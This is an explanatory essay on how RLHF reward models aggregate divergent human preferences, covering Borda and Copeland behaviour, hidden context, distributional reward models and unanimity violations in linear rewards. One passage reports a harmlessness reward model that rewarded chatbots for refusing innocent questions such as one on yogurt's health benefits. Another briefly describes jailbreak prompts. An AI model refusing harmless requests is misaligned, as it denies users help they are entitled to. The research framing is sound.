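The design relies on a theorem that splits any set of pairwise log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part in exactly one way. Each item's transitive score is its average log-odds against all the items, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. The averages are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. The differences between these scores give transitive parts of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 for the three pairs, which leaves a cyclic part of 0.8 for each pair. Okahara and colleagues use the same split to study dominance among animals, with a prior that shrinks the cyclic part unless the data support it.

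Huang and colleagues retrained all three kinds of model on the same data. The table gives average accuracy, and for the models with vectors it shows the better result from two vector lengths. RewardBench 2 is a harder benchmark in which a model must usually find the one correct response among four.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
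| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The General Preference Model's lead on RewardBench with Gemma shrinks from 7.4 points in the original experiment to 1.2 here, mostly because the Bradley–Terry model scored about 5 points higher this time. The hybrid model has a small lead throughout. But removing individual components changed its Llama results on RewardBench 2 by between −1.0 and +0.6 points, so its 0.9-point lead is weak evidence for the design.

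The gains on these two benchmarks are even weaker evidence for cycles. Both benchmarks specify which responses are better, so a single score that ranked those responses first would get every question right. The gains must have another immediate cause, perhaps the additional parameters or the factor that depends on the prompt. The "cyclic" part of the hybrid model may also not be purely cyclic. It averages to zero only if the response vectors average to zero, and in one trained Gemma model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may contain some of the transitive signal.

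Both teams also used their preference models to train chatbots, and language models judged the results. Zhang and colleagues' chatbot, trained with the larger General Preference Model, won 41.5% of comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo after three rounds of training, compared with 38.6% for Bradley–Terry. Its answers were 65% longer, and after a correction for length it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry, at 39.0% against 40.4%. After the same kind of correction, Huang and colleagues' best Llama chatbot reached 44.8%, compared with 40.1% for Bradley–Terry, and their best chatbot built on Gemma-2-9B reached 52.2%, compared with 48.8%. Both of their chatbots also used a new training schedule, which accounted for part of the gain with Llama. Huang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one human annotator, and the two agreed on 442 of 500 pairs.

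None of these experiments measures a gain from representing cycles in people's choices. The cycles came from a language model's ratings, and the gains on ordinary comparisons came from tests that contain no cycles. To measure such a gain, researchers would need to have people compare every pair in a set of responses several times, and record who gave each answer. They could then check whether a model that can represent cycles predicts a person's held-out choices better than a single score fitted to that person.

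## One reward fitted to helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on Anthropic's HH dataset. Each entry contains a conversation with a chatbot and two candidates for its final response. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the entries and the more harmless one in the other half. The training data for a standard reward model includes the conversation, the responses and the choice, but not which criterion the annotator used. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a single reward model learns from such a mixture.

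### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the utility of response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and assume that people pick the response with the higher utility. The share of choices that favour a over b, p(a, b), is then the probability that u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z) as z varies, with a tie counted as half.

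If z is the annotator's identity, hidden context is the same as preference heterogeneity. In the HH data, z is the question the annotator was answering. In other data, it could be the day of the week or random error. If z adds fresh, normally distributed noise to every utility, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which everyone may want the same thing. Differences between people are only one form of hidden context, so a method that detects hidden context has not necessarily found such differences.

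### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda order

The main theorem assumes an ideal case in which a developer has unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs from a fixed set of n responses, and fits an unconstrained Bradley–Terry score r to each response. In this case, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

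1. The fit minimises the logistic loss, which is the sum of −p(a, b) ln σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all ordered pairs.

2. If we raise r(a) slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to the sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c) over all the other responses c. At the minimum, this rate is zero for every response. The number of wins that the model predicts for a therefore equals the number that a actually gets:

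   Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c).

3. We can include a itself in both sums, since σ(0) and p(a, a) are both one half. Dividing by n then turns the right-hand side into a's Borda score:

   Borda(a) = f(r(a)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(c)) over all n responses c.

4. The function f is the same for every response, and it rises with t. A response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

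If some responses win every comparison with all the rest, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap between the two groups' scores always lowers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on squared scores to prevent this. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f, but f still increases with t, so the conclusion holds.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 back to Zermelo, who assumed that the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model. The theorem holds without that assumption, so it applies to any mixture of people or questions. It does require that each response's score can be set independently, so it fails for linear rewards, in which changing one weight changes many scores at once. It also requires fitting to the individual answers. Many developers first replace the answers on each pair with the majority's choice, and the fit then ranks responses by how many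 pairwise majorities they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

### A winner with half the average utility

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a locked door without the key. Response A explains how to pick the lock, B suggests calling a locksmith, and C scolds the user for asking. Of the annotators, 60% judge the responses on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness.

| Response | Utility, helpfulness group | Utility, harmlessness group | Average utility | Borda score | Fitted score |
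|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 57% | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.31 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30% | −1.24 |

Response A has twice the average utility of response B, and 60% of annotators prefer A to each of the other responses. The fitted reward still ranks B first and predicts that 58% of annotators will choose B over A, when only 40% do.

B comes ahead of A only because C is in the set. Everyone prefers B to C, while 40% prefer C to A, so comparisons with C raise B's score more than A's. If the developer draws the three responses at unequal rates, B has a higher Borda score than A only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. A language model that produces many paraphrases of the same scolding reply could therefore change the order of A and B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but the developer must decide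 how to measure similarity.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why the two orders differ by noting that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile across people's individual rankings. The helpfulness group gives A a utility of 10, but only its ranking of A as first of three affects the Borda score. If that utility rose to 1,000, the Borda score would stay at 57%.

The two orders agree when every response's utility varies around its own average in the same way, independently of the other responses. (The proof also needs a mild condition on the shape of the variation.) Careless errors might meet this condition, but lasting differences in taste usually don't. In the example, A's utility varies between 0 and 10 while B's is constant. With a linear reward and personal weights, person i's utility for x differs from the average by (wᵢ − w̄)·φ(x), which depends on the features of x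 and is nearly the same for similar responses. The orders may still agree in such a population, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. No other method can always recover the order of average utilities from these comparisons either, because they don't show how strongly anyone feels.

### Broad acceptance against strong support

Borda favours responses that most people rank fairly high over those that some people rank first and others last. Here, 40% of people rank A last, and nobody ranks B last.

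One argument for this is that it gives everyone equal influence. Tripling Ben's weights changed the self-driving car's decision under averaging, but it would not change his percentiles. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that, among voting rules that award points for each place in a ranking, Borda is the only one a developer can compute from the pairwise shares p(a, b). Plurality, for instance, requires knowing how many people rank each response first.

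Halpern and colleagues report the usual criticism of Borda, that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones. It can also neglect people with a strong need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A reward fitted to their choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This saves most users a little time, but a poorer student may miss out on a place at college as a result. Similarly, a response that an annotator ranks last loses the same number of comparisons whether it is tactless or dangerous.

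Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the helpfulness group in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall from 63% to 43% and the group's favourite, A, would come first.

These arguments don't settle whether Borda is a good rule in general. Broad acceptability seems a sensible aim for a chatbot's tone, but it is harder to defend when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. A developer who fits one reward to pooled comparisons applies Borda in both cases.

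### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to reveal hidden context. The method predicts a distribution of utilities for each response. They tested two variants.

The mean-and-variance variant predicts a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a). It takes an independent draw for each response, so the probability that a beats b is

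P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)).

The categorical variant predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The probability that a beats b is the total probability of the combinations where a's value is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Training uses the usual loss, −ln P(chosen over rejected).

The categorical variant can fit the locked-door example exactly. It gives A a value of 1 with probability 60% and 0 with probability 40%, and puts B at 5/9 and C at 4/9. A then beats each of the others 60% of the time and B always beats C, rates that no single set of scores can reproduce.

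To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted r² from regression:

r² = (variance of the mean utilities across responses) / (that variance + the average variance within a response's distribution).

If r² is 1, the responses account for all the variation in utility. The share attributed to hidden context, which includes random error as well as disagreement, is 1 − r².

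In the categorical variant, however, the same choices can produce very different values of r². Moving B to 8/9 and C to 1/9 in the example leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but it raises r² from 0.05 to 0.56 and gives B a higher mean than A. In a real model, the shared network and a small bonus for spread-out distributions help determine which of these solutions the model learns, so r² partly reflects the model's design.

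### The test on mixed labels

In the original HH data, the prompt often reveals whether annotators were asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. Most prompts in the helpfulness half are ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness half try to provoke harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models could distinguish the two kinds of prompt and score responses by the matching standard. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as confounding, because the type of prompt is correlated with the standard in the data.

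To break the link, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 and the human annotators applied the same standard, they agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators. The relabeled data therefore contain a sharper conflict than the original dataset, and much of that conflict comes from GPT-3.5's judgments.

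They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and measured r². All the values fell when the two standards were mixed.

| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The fall in the measure shows that it responds to a known source of hidden context. Its value alone means little, because the two variants differ by 0.26 on the same helpfulness labels.

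The next test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. One prompt, for example, is a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs, each with a safe and a harmful response to the same prompt, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

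The distributional models ordinarily ranked responses by mean utility, but for risk-averse selection they used the first percentile. In a normal distribution, the first percentile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 therefore scores −0.33 and ranks below a safe response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which scores 0.30.

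| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

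Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since both variants preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. Adding the risk-averse rule reduced the number of mistakes from 47, for the standard model on the same labels, to 25 with the categorical variant and 38 with the other, but it also lowered helpfulness accuracy by about 2 points. A difference of nine pairs out of 187 could easily be chance. The larger reduction is better evidence, but only about a reward model's choices between ready-made responses, because Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these rewards.

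A reward model can also avoid jailbreaks by favouring refusals. The model trained only on harmlessness labels almost never preferred a harmful response, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found a related fault in a harmlessness reward model trained on the HH data. It rewarded chatbots for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second reward model not used in the training penalised the same refusals.

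Risk aversion also depends on where each person's utility is set to zero, which comparisons cannot reveal. Suppose that including information about the Pell Grant raises utility by 10 for 20% of students and lowers it by 1 for the rest. If we set the utility of leaving it out to 0 for everyone, the worst outcome is −1 with the information and 0 without it, so a risk-averse rule leaves it out. If we instead set the utility of including it to 0 for everyone, the worst outcome is 0 with the information and −10 without it, so the same rule includes it. Both sets of utilities predict the same choices. Average utility is higher with the information in both cases.

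### Later tests of the method

The 2023 results came from a small model and partly artificial labels. Later researchers tested the idea on pairs that several people had judged. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed substantially on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After examining a sample by hand, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from personal taste or unclear prompts. Annotators often differed over how long or how technical a response should be. Errors in the responses contributed to a minority of disagreements.

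They then tested whether reward models could identify which pairs people would disagree about. They measured this as the probability that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair without such disagreement, so 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
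| Mean and variance, 2023 version | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, revised | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The 2023 version detected disagreement only slightly better than chance and was much less accurate than Bradley–Terry. The revised version also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong. During training, it accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike, which the 2023 version ignored by drawing each utility independently. These changes restored the accuracy, but even the best model detected disagreement only moderately well.

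Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that a plain mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry, so the low accuracy in the earlier test may owe something to how the model was trained. They identify a different weakness. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot fix the size of the spread. (The value of r² in this variant survives, because it is a ratio.)

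Their remedy is to label individual responses as well as pairs, with two thresholds such as "acceptable" and "good". If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. For models trained on MultiPref, these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% with Bradley–Terry to as much as 82.1%. But the labels came from other reward models and language models, so the gain may partly reflect information already in those models. On a benchmark of human preferences, the version with the highest RewardBench score reached 56.3%, below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

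A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it cannot represent opinions that cluster around two different ratings. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Diffusion Reward Models* that 24% of responses in HelpSteer2 received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Their model, which can produce a distribution of any shape, predicted several separate peaks for 63% of these responses, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean before choosing the best response improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. This suggests that risk aversion adds little to ordinary selection, but most of the tests concerned correct answers or ordinary quality, so they do not rule out larger gains on jailbreaks.

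### Knowing that people disagree without knowing who

Even a perfect distribution of utilities for each response would leave out how one person's opinions of different responses are related. Suppose half of one population likes both of two responses, D and E, and the other half dislikes both. In a second population, half likes only D and the other half likes only E. Each response has the same distribution in both populations, and each beats the other half the time. But letting users choose between D and E would please everyone in the second population and only half of the first.

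As in the 60/40 population, knowing the distribution does not help predict an individual's choice. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) simulated two kinds of user, one who wanted helpful responses and one who wanted honest ones, and kept only pairs on which they disagreed. With Llama-2-7B, a Bradley–Terry model predicted 47.2% of choices correctly and distributional preference learning predicted 49.5%. A model that also saw a few of the same user's other choices reached 76.4%.

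## How a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

When every response has its own free score, a Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda order. A response that everyone prefers to another also wins more comparisons overall, so the fit ranks it higher. But in a linear reward model, all scores depend on the same few weights, and the weights that best fit the comparisons as a whole can rank a response below one that everyone likes less.

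### Voting with weight vectors

Ge and colleagues study this problem in a setting they call linear social choice. Each person i has a weight vector wᵢ and ranks a fixed set of items by wᵢ·φ(x). An aggregation rule takes everyone's rankings and must return a ranking that a single weight vector w can produce. Ordinary voting rules can return any ranking, but most rankings are unavailable here because, for a fixed number of features, the number of rankings that weight vectors can produce grows only as a power of the number of items.

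In this setting, the two standards from voting theory become:

- Unanimity: if wᵢ·φ(x) > wᵢ·φ(y) for every person i, then w·φ(x) > w·φ(y).
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some weight vector produces it, the rule must return that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that the usual way of fitting a reward model can violate both. Their theorem covers any rule that adds up a convex penalty over all people and pairs, as long as the penalty for a correctly ordered pair can fall below the penalty for a tie. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all meet this condition. The theorem assumes everyone ranks every item without error, so collecting more data would not prevent the violations.

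The violations come from fitting a vector to pooled comparisons, not from using one shared vector. The averaging method proposed for the Moral Machine also uses one vector, the average w̄ of the individual weights, but it never reverses a preference that all the individual models share. If everyone prefers x to y, the lead that w̄ gives to x, w̄·(φ(x) − φ(y)), is an average of positive numbers and is therefore positive.

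### Six answers and two opinions

The proof uses six items with two features. Suppose the items are chatbot answers and the features are length and clarity, both measured relative to answer c. Answers a, b and c each have a near copy that is slightly shorter, and the copy of c is also slightly clearer. Two thirds of people have the weights (1, 3), so they like length but care more about clarity. The other third have the weights (−1, 0) and only want short answers. The last column shows the result of fitting one linear Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices on all 15 pairs.

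| Answer | Length, clarity | Score for the majority | Score for the minority | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5.00 | −2.0 | 0.93 |
| Copy of a | 1.9, 1 | 4.90 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4.00 | −1.0 | 0.51 |
| Copy of b | 0.9, 1 | 3.90 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| Copy of c | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Everyone prefers the copy of c to c. The majority likes the copy's extra clarity more than it dislikes the shorter length, and the minority likes the copy because it is shorter. But the fitted weights are (0.42, 0.09), which give c a higher reward than the copy. The model therefore predicts that 49% of people will choose the copy, when all of them do.

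The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency. At least two thirds of people agree with the majority's ranking on every pair, and the weights (1, 3) produce that ranking, so the rule should have returned it.

In the general version, each copy has ε less of the first feature, and the copy of c gains δε of the second. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. As ε shrinks, the fitted weights approach (0.47, 0), which give the copy of c a score of −0.47ε. The published proof gives the majority's weights as (1, 1), but those weights would rank c above its copy. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the proof contains a wrong weight vector and that the theorem holds once it is corrected. In this example, the weights (1, 3) correct the error.

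### Why the fit gives up the unanimous pair

Two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer a to c. The total penalty on each pair is lowest when the majority's choice leads by ln 2, or 0.69, and it increases without limit as the lead grows in either direction. The three leads can't all be 0.69, since a's lead over c is the sum of the other two. When the copies are very close to the originals, the fitted leads are 0.47 for a over b, 0.47 for b over c, and 0.94 for a over c.

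Those leads determine both weights. Answers a and b differ only in length, by one unit, so the weight on length is 0.47. Answers b and c differ by one unit of each feature, and their scores also differ by 0.47, so the weight on clarity is zero.

The comparison between c and its copy has little influence on this result, because a comparison affects the weights in proportion to the difference in features between its two answers, and c and its copy barely differ. In the table's example, ranking the copy first would reduce the average person's penalty on that pair by about 0.02 but add about 0.05 to the penalty on the other 14 pairs. If the unanimous comparison were counted five times, the copy would rank first.

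Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe the disputed comparisons as limiting the size of the weights. Without disputes, the weights could grow without limit, and even a tiny difference in clarity would eventually produce a large lead. Disputes penalize large weights, so the fit puts its limited weight on the directions in which comparisons are most numerous or the items differ most.

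A limit on the weights can cause a reversal even with one person. Suppose her weights are (0.5, 1) and she compares items at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). She scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she prefers the third item to the second. If the fitted vector must have length one, the logistic loss is lowest near (1.00, 0.06), which ranks the second item above the third. Under this limit, a large weight on the first feature greatly reduces the loss on the two comparisons with the first item, while ranking the other two items correctly would reduce the loss only slightly.

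Hollender and Kraiczy also show that four items are enough for a reversal with two groups. If we remove the copies of a and b, the weights approach (0.36, 0.16) as ε shrinks, and the copy of c still loses. Three items would not be enough in two dimensions unless they lay on a line. If they did not, the two weights could produce any set of score differences between them, as free scores would.

### Rules that use only majorities

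Ge and colleagues prove that fitting the reward to the majority's choice on each pair, instead of to individual answers, achieves pairwise majority consistency. In the example, multiplying the weights (1, 3) by ever larger numbers brings the penalty on every pair towards zero. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, so its penalty is at least ln 2. The guarantee requires that the weights can grow without limit, so a developer who restricts their size can lose it, as the example with one person shows.

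However, Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule based only on which answer the majority prefers in each pair can violate unanimity. Their example has five people, four features and nine answers. Four specialist answers each have a value of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. Four others each have −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. The ninth, an all-rounder, has ⅕ on every feature.

Each person ranks one specialist first and the all-rounder second, and no specialist is the favourite of more than two people. The all-rounder therefore beats every other answer by a majority. But no weight vector gives it the highest score, because its score is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other answers scores the full amount.

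A linear rule must therefore rank something above the all-rounder. Suppose it chooses the first specialist. The same majorities could have come from five people who all ranked other specialists first, and so all preferred the all-rounder to the first specialist. Ge and colleagues construct such a group for every answer the rule might choose. Since the rule uses only the majorities, it must reverse a unanimous preference in at least one case.

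Counting individual disagreements instead of majorities does not solve the problem either. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, summed over people and pairs. Its linear version satisfies pairwise majority consistency but can violate unanimity. In Ge and colleagues' example, six people have seven weights each. All six agree that the first weight should be larger than the second. Five of the six agree with each of six other statements: the second should be larger than the third, the third larger than the fourth, and so on, ending with the seventh larger than the first. These seven statements cannot all hold. The order of one pair of items depends on the unanimous statement, while the order of three pairs depends on each of the others. Giving up the unanimous statement therefore adds 6 disagreements and giving up any other adds 12, so the rule gives up the unanimous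 one.

### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues' repair starts from each item's Copeland score, its number of majority wins. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top:

1. Consider only weight vectors that rank every unanimous pair correctly. At least one exists, because each person's own vector does so.
2. Give first place to the item with the highest Copeland score among those that some remaining weight vector ranks first.
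3. Keep only the weight vectors that agree with the places filled so far, and fill the next place in the same way.

The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an item first if a majority of people do. An item in first place stays there if someone moves it up their own ranking. A computer can check each candidate for each place with a linear program, so the method is feasible for a moderate number of items. In the example with six answers, it returns the majority's ranking.

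The rule would be hard to apply to a reward model. It requires the majority's preference on every pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, but most responses in a training set appear in only one comparison. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from a sample, or fitting each person's weights and using them to fill in the missing comparisons. The rule also depends on each person ranking items by a weighted sum. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that it returns nothing if no weight vector ranks all the unanimous pairs correctly.

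Many weight vectors can produce the same ranking of the original items, and they may rank new responses differently. The rule doesn't specify which to use. It also inherits the Copeland score's bias towards majorities. In the example, the third of people who want short answers lose all 14 disputed pairs.

### More flexible reward models

Free scores respect unanimity, but models between a weighted sum and free scores can still violate it. Hollender and Kraiczy studied reward models that are polynomials in the features, while people's own preferences still follow weighted sums. They prove that for any fixed degree, some set of items leads to violations of both standards.

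In the construction, two thirds of people care only about having more of the first feature, x, and one third only about having more of the second, y. The items are arranged so that those with more x have much less y, so the majority's favourites have the lowest totals of the two features. The best-fitting polynomial is close to −x − y. It reproduces the majority's order on the disputed pairs, but it gives a lower score to an item with slightly more of both features, which everyone prefers.

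The construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 items for polynomials of degree k, which is 8 items for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. It therefore needs a larger and more carefully arranged set of items to make a more flexible model fail. A flexible enough model can give every item in a given dataset its own score, so the theorem doesn't imply that the dataset will cause a violation however flexible the model is.

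Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for unanimity with small neural networks. The result covers networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

### Comparisons that cover every direction

Changing the data can prevent a reversal where changing the model doesn't. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons' difference vectors, φ(x) − φ(y), cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two people have different directions of preference. The guarantee extends to pairs outside the training data.

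The logistic loss gives each comparison a penalty of −ln σ(s), where s is the lead that the model gives to the chosen item. This penalty equals −s/2 plus a function that is the same for s and −s. When comparisons cover all directions evenly, the symmetric part depends only on the length of the fitted vector, so the −s/2 part determines its direction. That part is lowest when the vector points along the average of people's weight vectors, each scaled to length one. As we saw, such an average always agrees with any unanimous preference, though it gives a minority less than a proportional share of disputes, as in Feffer and colleagues' two-group model.

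Hollender and Kraiczy's own proof also covers other convex losses. With evenly spread comparisons, each person's total penalty falls as the fitted vector turns towards her own. If the fitted vector ranked a unanimous pair incorrectly, turning it in the direction from the rejected option to the preferred one would bring it closer to everyone's vector and lower everyone's penalty, so the original vector could not have been the best fit.

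The fit can reverse a unanimous preference even when the comparisons cover directions evenly, if the difference vectors are longer in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with two groups of almost equal size and almost opposite preferences. A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. This leaves every person's linear preferences unchanged, because length doesn't affect which item they prefer.

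In the example with six answers, this change corrects the order. As ε shrinks, the fitted weights now approach about (0.27, 1.13), and the copy of c scores higher than c. But rescaling does not guarantee the correct order in general. If the data contained many more disputed comparisons among long and short answers, they would again outweigh the unanimous one.

Balancing the directions is harder. A developer can give more weight to comparisons in rare directions, but may need to collect new ones for directions that have none. Hollender and Kraiczy do not yet have a bound on how many comparisons this would take. For an embedding with hundreds or thousands of numbers, covering every direction evenly may be impractical, so they suggest looking for more targeted ways to choose comparisons.

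Evenly spread data still do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. With two groups, that standard requires the fitted vector to match the larger group's direction exactly, even if the group makes up only 51% of people. If its share fell to 49%, the vector would have to switch to the other group's direction. A developer may prefer a vector that moves gradually between the two directions as the groups' shares change.

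### Measuring the departure from linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues do not assume that any weight vector can meet the standards. They add an adjustment, called slack, to each item's score:

r(x) = w·φ(x) + s(x).

The method then finds the weights and adjustments that rank every unanimous pair and every majority pair correctly, by a margin of at least η, while keeping the total size of the adjustments as small as possible. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some majority pairs to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones. A solution always exists, and a single linear program finds it.

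Suppose three answers have zero, one and two examples, and everyone prefers one example to two and two to none. No weight on the number of examples produces this order. The smallest total slack that allows it is 1.5η, with a weight of η/2 and all the slack on the answer with one example. With the slack included, the scores are 0, 2η and η. Halving the required lead η would halve the slack without making people's preferences any more linear, so slack is meaningful only relative to η.

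Slack belongs to particular items, so it cannot help score a new response. Only the weights can, and the weights that minimise slack may still misrank many pairs when used alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which grows with how far the weighted sum falls short of the required lead on each pair. Increasing this penalty tends to reduce the weighted sum's errors but increase slack.

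Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to help groups find common ground. In each of the 2,710 votes in the data, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic. They repeatedly sampled 500 votes and represented each statement by an embedding of 768 numbers. The table shows how often the weighted sum alone reversed people's preferences.

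| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack with the added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The method reduced violations from 17.51% to 1.39%, removing about 92% of them. Nasipuri and colleagues describe this as a 16.12% reduction, but that figure is in percentage points.

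The smallest total slack was about 0.002, with η set to 0.00001. A model that relied on slack alone would have needed about 0.02, so using the embedding reduced the slack by about nine tenths. But the model had 768 weights to fit 500 small sets of rankings, and Nasipuri and colleagues measured the reversals on the same pairs they used for fitting. The results therefore do not show that the weights would rank new statements better.

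The comparison with Bradley–Terry also changes both the loss and the labels. The added penalty is a hinge loss on the majority's choice for each pair, while Bradley–Terry fits individual choices. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the majority's choices would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels. The slack method also treats a unanimous pair the same as one that only three of the five people agree on. Its weighted sum therefore cannot guarantee that unanimous preferences are preserved, and it still reversed some of them.

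### How often to expect reversals

The Habermas Machine data are the most direct evidence of how often an ordinary fit reverses a unanimous preference. The three percentages for Bradley–Terry imply that all five people agreed on about a quarter of pairs, or roughly 750 pairs in a sample of 500 votes. The fit reversed about 17 of these unanimous preferences. Most of these errors were avoidable, since the slack method reversed far fewer on the same pairs. Reversals of a preference held by only three or four of the five people were about ten times as common.

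Complete agreement also becomes rare as the number of people grows. If each person has a 90% chance of preferring x to y, all five people in a group will prefer x 59% of the time, but all fifty people in a larger group will do so only 0.5% of the time. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) notes that unanimity therefore has no bearing on most real elections, because there is no pair of candidates that every voter ranks the same way. It proposes a graded measure that ranges from 0, when a rule reverses a unanimous preference, to 1, when at least half the voters support the result on every pair.

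A graded measure suits reward models because the same mechanism can reverse a nearly unanimous preference. If 5% of people in the example preferred c to its copy, the comparison would affect the weights even less, and the copy would still lose. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. They still consider the unanimity requirement worth testing because a rule that violates it overrides the strongest possible agreement, which every standard voting rule follows.

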